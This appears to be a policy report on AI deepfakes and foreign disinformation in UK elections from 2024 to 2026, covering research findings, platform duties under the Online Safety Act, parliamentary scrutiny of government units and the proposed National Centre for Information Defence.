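CETaS followed AI-generated content throughout June and July 2024. It found 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK campaign, and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections*. Most of the viral British examples came from members of the public, many of whom said they were joking or trolling. CETaS concluded that ordinary bots mattered more than AI.

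Stockwell told a Commons committee in January 2025, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, that there was no conclusive evidence that AI-made falsehoods had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. Such falsehoods were few compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, he wrote, and often reached people who already agreed with them. He went further than the Bureau on the Facebook pages, citing ABC's report as evidence of "state-sponsored networks linked to the Russian government".

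Stockwell also found other kinds of harm. People had made deepfake pornography of female politicians, several of whom described their distress. A profile picture that looked edited started a false rumour that a Reform UK candidate was AI-generated, and he received abuse as a result. Some voters could not tell whether what they were watching was real.

The count of 16 is a minimum because it covers only cases that went viral and that researchers could confirm. Surveys cannot easily fill the gap, because people would not recall a convincing fake as a fake. About 6% of people in a Turing Institute survey recalled seeing a political deepfake, while more than 90% worried about their effects, according to Election Analysis' *The AI election that wasn't*. The finding also reflects the technology of mid-2024, and Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, wrote that the tools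 had evolved rapidly since.

### What voters and observers reported

Many voters thought they had seen false or misleading claims. In an Electoral Commission survey, 61% said they had seen misleading information about parties' policies and 52% about candidates. Ofcom commissioned a YouGov poll in the week before the vote and published the results in *UK General Election survey 2024 report* (2024). According to Full Fact, 60% of respondents said they had seen false or misleading election material at least once in the previous week, and 46% were unsure whether they had seen a deepfake. *Four in ten UK adults encountered misinformation or deepfakes* (Villegas, 2024) put the figure at just over 40% using the same poll. The result depends on which answers are counted.

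Respondents decided for themselves what was misleading, and some were probably thinking of an opponent's leaflet. The surveys therefore measure how much people distrusted what they saw and cannot show how much of it came from abroad.

The Commission found that 83% of the public had high confidence in the polls and 87% thought them free from fraud and abuse, a marked rise since 2019, according to the UK Government's *Government response to Electoral Commission reports on the 2024 elections*. The Commission's recommendations listed there dealt with matters such as voter ID, postal votes and the abuse of candidates, and none concerned disinformation or foreign interference. Yet the elections minister, Rushanara Ali, wrote in her foreword of a "crisis of confidence in our political system", and listed concerns about foreign interference among the causes.

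International observers from ODIHR reached much the same view as ministers. They concluded that disinformation and interference were a major topic before the vote, but that "no significant cases were reported by election day" (ODIHR, 2025). The five experts were in the country for less than three weeks and probably relied on what others had found.

### Effects on the result and effects on trust

The independent evidence fits the official statement that there was no major operation. Investigators found several small or clumsy operations but did not show that any had changed votes. But the government has not published the "relevant thresholds", so outsiders cannot tell how much interference would cross them, or whether officials set them before the campaign.

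Jarvis said the campaign was calm partly because the vote came earlier than expected and most people did not think it would be close. He told the committee that with a tighter race at a later date, "it might have been a different story". If he is right, the quiet campaign is weak evidence that British defences worked, because hostile states may have had less time and less to gain.

Researchers at CREST concluded that there is no adequate way to estimate the impact of foreign disinformation on the UK. They distinguished between the effort a state puts in, the number of people exposed and the effect on those people. Global Witness estimated exposure, whereas Jarvis made a claim about effect, which is much harder to establish. Counts of views and engagement are borrowed from marketing and are likely to mislead, so the government could be overestimating or underestimating the damage. At least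 six departments and agencies work on the problem, but they have no shared view of its scale. Some effects may also build up over years, and an assessment of one six-week campaign would miss them.

Bill Esterson, a Labour MP on the JCNSS, asked Jarvis in March 2025 how the government monitored the long-term effects of interference on trust. Jarvis replied that working closely with allies was key. The committee wrote to him on 16 July, noting that he had given no detail of any such monitoring. It recommended that the Taskforce track effects on trust in democracy and participation, as well as on results and voting intentions. It cited Professor Rory Cormac, who had told its predecessor that the bigger threat was to the "perceived legitimacy" of elections.

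The committee asked for a reply by 8 October, and Jarvis responded on 15 October (Jarvis, 2025, *Correspondence from Dan Jarvis MBE MP, Security Minister*). A week later, he answered a parliamentary question about the potential impact of Russian misinformation on democracy by pointing to the Taskforce's work and to new guidance from MI5's National Protective Security Authority (Jarvis, 2025, *Russia*). In June 2026, a member of the Lords who had just read a published report by the Taskforce's French equivalent called it "extraordinary" that the British body "does so little to inform Parliament or public" (Westminster Brief, *Democratic Institutions*).

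## After the election: later votes, scrutiny by MPs and the planned national centre, 2025 to December 2026

### New legal duties for platforms

The Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content took effect on 17 March 2025, too late for the 2024 election. Since then, platforms have had a legal duty to deal with one form of election interference, whether or not the team contacts them.

That form is the foreign interference offence in section 13 of the National Security Act 2023. In outline, to commit it, a person must use prohibited means, which include coercion and misrepresenting who they are. They must also intend a listed effect, such as interfering in British political processes, and either act for a foreign power or intend to benefit one.

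The Online Safety Act makes this a "priority offence". Platforms must assess the risk that people will use their services to commit it and have systems for removing such content once they know about it. The Foreign Affairs Committee's March 2026 report on disinformation quoted the Online Safety Network as saying that a company can comply without removing every illegal post, because the law requires only an appropriate system. Ofcom judges whether the system is good enough and can take enforcement action if it is not.

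Suppose fifty accounts posing as British nurses share a forged party document during a campaign. NSOIT can refer the posts if they seem to break a platform's rules on fake accounts, but the company can ignore the referral. If the company has reasonable grounds to infer that a foreign state is behind the accounts, however, the posts are illegal content, and ignoring them could count against the company when Ofcom examines its systems. Companies can also relax their own rules, even in a crisis, but only Parliament can change the foreign interference offence.

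Ofcom's first codes of practice under the new regime contain no measures written specifically for foreign interference, although Rowland told the Foreign Affairs Committee that several general measures apply. Ofcom has consulted on further steps for riskier platforms, including crisis protocols and checks on the software that recommends posts to users. Rowland expected the results in autumn 2026.

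Lawful falsehoods remain largely outside the Act. The Act required Ofcom to set up an advisory committee on disinformation and misinformation, which began work in April 2025 under a new name, the Online Information Advisory Committee. Its terms of reference exclude lawful but harmful material such as electoral misinformation. Voluntary referral is still the government's main way to get a platform to look at a particular post of that kind.

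The companies seemed unevenly prepared. When the committee questioned TikTok, Meta and X, only TikTok's representative knew the foreign interference offence well, and he described a covert network from Iran that had targeted the UK. The representatives of Meta and X gave examples of influence operations but could not explain how their companies' detection work related to the offence.

### The elections of May 2025 and May 2026

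England's local elections on 1 May 2025 came about six weeks after the duties took effect. At the April 2026 hearing, Thornberry asked Narayan for one example, from the year since then, of a platform removing foreign interference in British democracy. He could not give one but offered to ask the platforms for data. He added that, to his knowledge, there had been no significant national elections in that time. Rowland said that platforms do remove such content and publish some information about it. Neither described any threat to the May 2025 vote.

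The elections of 7 May 2026 were larger, covering the Scottish Parliament, the Welsh Senedd and many English councils. Narayan recalled that by mid-April the Taskforce had been discussing preparations for at least four months, starting well before the short campaign. Rowland said her officials were meeting platforms every week about information threats, more often than usual because of the elections. Her team covers threats of every origin, so she could not say how much of that time was spent on threats from foreign states.

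Jarvis had told MPs in January that the government was preparing for safe elections and assessing technology to detect deepfakes. He withheld operational details on national security grounds, according to a summary of the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Correspondence with the Minister for Security, Home Office, and Minister of State* (2026). The Electoral Commission led a trial of detection software the same year. Three researchers questioned its value in *Burnham’s Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank. They argued that detecting a deepfake achieves little if nobody can get it removed or quickly tell the public that it is false.

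Electoral law can also leave a gap between campaigns. Vijay Rangarajan, the Electoral Commission's chief executive, told the Foreign Affairs Committee about a deepfake in which a sitting MP appeared to announce his defection to another party. The authorities did not treat it as a crime because it circulated outside an election period. Rangarajan warned that foreign actors prepare interference between elections and activate it later. If he is right, the election cell, which sits for about six weeks, begins work after much of the preparation is done.

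These statements all date from before polling day in May 2026 or concern general preparations. They show that officials were in closer contact with platforms than usual, but not whether foreign states attempted more than the low level of activity Jarvis reported in 2024.

### Narayan's refusal to give figures

The government had told Parliament that it made 180 referrals in 2024, but at the April hearing Narayan refused to give Whittingdale the number of referrals or the removal rate for the past year, saying they could expose the team's capacity. He said ministers would discuss the terms on which the team operates, but not the detail of its activity. Thornberry replied that this made it "a little difficult" to hold him to account.

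Narayan's reason is weak for an annual total. A monthly series might help a hostile state work out when its posts had escaped notice, but an annual total would not. It would also reveal little about staffing, because analysts spend time on reports and warnings that never become referrals. DSIT had released the same kind of figure for 2024, and he did not explain why a later one would be more dangerous.

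Whittingdale then asked Narayan whether he was satisfied with the platforms' response. Narayan said the team had generally found "a satisfactory level of engagement", but stressed that this applied only to its narrow field of threats to public safety and national security. He remained extremely concerned about disinformation more widely. His answer does not establish how often platforms removed the content the team referred, because a company can engage with every referral and still reject most of them.

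Whittingdale supported his call for a report to Parliament on the team's work with an example from his time as a minister, when false claims about the causes of Covid-19 led people to attack mobile phone masts. He argued that such examples would show the public that the team deals with real harm. Narayan said he wanted more public awareness of such threats but that the Foreign Office took the lead where foreign states were involved. When pressed again, he offered to write to the committee and brief it regularly, as far as he could without compromising the team's work.

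He did not commit to publishing a report. A briefing could help the committee's eleven members judge the team, but the public would learn nothing from it if it were held in private. Platforms' own figures might provide some of the missing information. Ofcom will be able to require the largest services to publish transparency reports, and Rowland said foreign interference "might be a candidate" for inclusion. These reports would show what companies removed, but not which removals followed a request from NSOIT.

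### Iranian accounts posing as Scottish nationalists

The committee's main example of muddled responsibility was a network of more than 1,300 X accounts purportedly run by young Scots campaigning for independence. Some used photographs of handsome men in kilts. The accounts had received more than 224 million views. Many stopped posting in June 2025 during internet blackouts in Iran and resumed a few weeks later. After the American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites that month, accounts in the network posted in support of Iran's Supreme Leader for a while before returning to Scottish independence. Thornberry said they had gone offline again during the more recent attack on Iran.

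The blackouts are strong evidence that people in Iran ran the accounts, but weaker evidence about who gave the orders. Thornberry thought there was "no argument" that this was foreign interference. Philip Rycroft, a former senior civil servant who led an independent review of interference in British politics, was more cautious. Alan Gemmell, a Labour MP, cited Rycroft's finding at the hearing that nothing in the public domain would let people tell whether foreign interference or something else was behind the Iranian activity.

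Thornberry asked which minister was dealing with the accounts. She had already asked Jarvis and another minister, Darren Jones, and both had pointed to DSIT. Narayan said that the Home Office was responsible for the criminal offence, while X had to comply with the Online Safety Act and Ofcom had to make sure it did. He was the junior minister responsible for the Act, and the Technology Secretary was the senior one. He later said that the Foreign Office was best placed to decide whether the government should tell the public about a foreign operation.

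Ofcom's chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, had told Thornberry that the three conditions of the offence set a high bar, both for platforms having to act and for Ofcom holding them to account. But Narayan called the bar low, because a platform needs only reasonable grounds to infer interference, not conclusive proof.

Both descriptions can be accurate. The standard of proof is modest, but a platform has to meet it for every part of the offence, including the link to a foreign power, which operators work hardest to hide. A profile that claims to be Scottish but is run from Tehran plainly misrepresents its owner. Without intelligence about who paid or directed that person, X could argue that it had no grounds to infer anything more. Narayan said he had seen no evidence from Ofcom that the law was inadequate, but would try to widen it if such evidence appeared. Dawes's letter to Thornberry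 appears to be an initial piece of that evidence.

X told the committee that it had acted against "a number of" the accounts after media reports and its own checks. NSOIT could have referred the accounts under X's rules about fake accounts without proving Iranian involvement, because the team looks at threats to UK audiences whoever is behind them. Narayan did not say whether the team had noticed the network or contacted X about it. The accounts had been campaigning on the central question of Scottish politics less than a year before a Scottish election.

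### One centre or better law?

The Foreign Affairs Committee published its report on 27 March 2026, less than three weeks before it questioned Narayan. It counted seven departments with some responsibility for countering foreign information operations and concluded that none was in overall charge. It said the system "seems to prioritise discussion and bureaucracy over action". The Taskforce and JESP brought the departments together, but the committee thought their structure suited election security better than the wider threat. The committee said the Home Office led on hostile information aimed at UK audiences, while Narayan said DSIT did.

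The committee recommended a National Counter Disinformation Centre with a basis in law, a public role and oversight by Parliament. The British model for the centre was the National Cyber Security Centre, which the government created in 2016 to bring cyber experts from government, the agencies and business into one organisation. The committee also pointed to bodies in Sweden, Ukraine and France. It wanted the government to declassify examples that would mean something to the public, because it believed officials classified too much.

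Rycroft reached a similar conclusion. Edward Morello, a Liberal Democrat MP, told Narayan that Rycroft had found no official who could confidently explain how the parts of the system fitted together. According to RUSI, Rycroft called the division between domestic and foreign work "almost completely irrelevant in dealing with this problem". That division affects NSOIT because its analysts may see a story spreading in Britain while another department holds information about where it began.

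Narayan agreed that the country's response was too small but doubted that a new institution would fix it. He argued that each department had built up its own strengths: the Home Office through policing and security, the Foreign Office through its knowledge of other states, and DSIT and Ofcom through their work on the online world. As a former civil servant, he had seen several reorganisations and thought they were rarely the answer.

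He preferred stronger law and tougher enforcement, concentrated where they would intrude least on free speech. The state could act more firmly during elections and crises, and against foreign actors, whose claim to free expression in British politics is weaker. Users could also get more control, including the power to opt out of anonymous content on the main platforms from 2027. He wanted more investment in AI and in teaching people to judge what they see online.

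The Iranian case shows that these two answers are hard to separate. A better law would not have helped X identify who was behind the accounts, and a new centre could not have forced X to remove them. But a centre that combined intelligence with NSOIT's reading of public posts could have given X and Ofcom the grounds that existing law requires for inferring state involvement. This is a stronger argument for the committee's proposal than the number of departments, because seven bodies can work well if they share evidence promptly.

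The Foreign Affairs Committee published the government's response on 8 June 2026. Eight days later, according to the record on Westminster Brief, Thornberry told the Commons that Britain's defences were "worryingly weak" and that both her committee and Rycroft had recommended a statutory centre. Her continued pressure suggests that the response had not promised one.

### The break-up of DSIT

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and reorganised the government in his first week. *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a Cabinet Office fact sheet dated 22 July, explained that other departments would take over DSIT's work. AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, went to the Cabinet Office, and science and innovation went to an enlarged business department. The culture department, now the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, was to "bring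 together levers on online safety, mis- and disinformation".

The Cabinet Office did not mention NSOIT, and the government does not appear to have said publicly which department the team now belongs to. The culture department is the most likely, but this is an inference from its having taken over the policies the team serves. The team also began in that department.

RUSI's researchers welcomed the change. DSIT had been trying to attract investment from the large technology companies while also confronting them about harm on their services, and the researchers thought it had often put investment first. Separating the two tasks could make ministers more willing to press a platform that ignores referrals. The researchers wanted the culture department to do the long-term work of building resilience, but argued that a new unit or agency should detect and respond to threats.

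The body they propose would go well beyond the present role of NSOIT, which reads only public pages and has no power to compel anyone. It would use laws such as the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act, which governs some forms of covert surveillance, and would share intelligence with the agencies. If NSOIT moved into it, the team's present safeguards, written for analysts who read public posts, would not be enough.

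### The National Centre for Information Defence

In his first speech to the United Nations General Assembly, on 22 September, Burnham announced a National Centre for Information Defence "to detect, attribute and disrupt" hostile states' information attacks. He had told security chiefs to begin work on it. Markovic (2026), in *UK gears up for fight against Russia’s disinformation machine*, reported his argument that the centre was needed because Russian agencies had forged the branding of 28 British organisations, including the BBC, and had tried to interfere in the 2019 election, and because AI would "multiply the threat".

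The Cabinet Office appears to be leading the centre's design, with the intelligence agencies, other departments, the police and social media companies also involved, according to *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation* (Martin, 2026). Burnham did not say whether the centre would have a basis in law. Sophie Williams-Dunning, one of the RUSI researchers, told Martin she hoped the plan would lead to an agency that answers to Parliament rather than another small unit within a department. Joe Devanny of King's College London thought the plan could mean anything from a new name for existing work to a serious rethink.

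"Disrupt" is the least clear of the three verbs. Britain has used sanctions, domain seizures and arrests against foreign networks, and once used offensive cyber operations against Islamic State propaganda, but these powers belong to many bodies. Viginum, the French agency that MPs often cite, mainly detects and exposes foreign campaigns. It acts only against foreign operations that use fake accounts, bots or similar deception, and it does not rule on whether a claim is true.

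Critics fear that the centre will end up watching British citizens. Hurfurt (2026), in *Burnham's disinformation unit could repeat Covid-era censorship*, accepted that Russian troll farms are a threat but pointed to the army's 77th Brigade. The government had described the brigade's work as focused abroad, but it later emerged that the brigade had also looked at posts in Britain during the pandemic. Nigel Farage called the planned centre a "Ministry of Truth". Wes Streeting, the Defence Secretary, said the government was "not interested in policing domestic political dissent".

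The earlier dispute over the CDU's reports makes the worry reasonable, although the brigade's record cannot show how a different body will behave. Streeting's assurance covers the government's intentions, but the practical risk comes from the method, because analysts looking for Iranians who pretend to be Scottish nationalists also have to read posts by real ones. A rule like Viginum's would limit what the centre could act on, but Parliament would still need to decide what the centre may collect and keep.

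Some supporters of the centre also criticised the plan. Jankowicz (2026), in *The UK Gets Serious About Countering Disinformation*, liked the centre's name and Burnham's emphasis on helping people become more resilient. She had led a US government disinformation board that collapsed in 2022 after accusations of censorship, and she thought Burnham had invited the same accusations by not explaining what the centre would not do. She also objected to his singling out far-right narratives, because she believed that focusing on harms such as people losing their savings or their vote would have won wider trust.

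Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had almost the opposite concern to Hurfurt's. In July 2025 her committee had recommended a single body to counter state disinformation. She welcomed the plan but warned that it did not address domestic misinformation. NSOIT's remit covers both. If the centre absorbed the team and dealt only with hostile states, another body would have to take on cases like Southport, where officials saw no specific signs of foreign interference at the time. If the team stayed separate, two groups of analysts would often read the same posts before anyone knew where they came from.

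The prime minister's office promised more information "in due course". By early December 2026 the government did not appear to have published the centre's powers, budget or opening date, or said whether NSOIT would join it.
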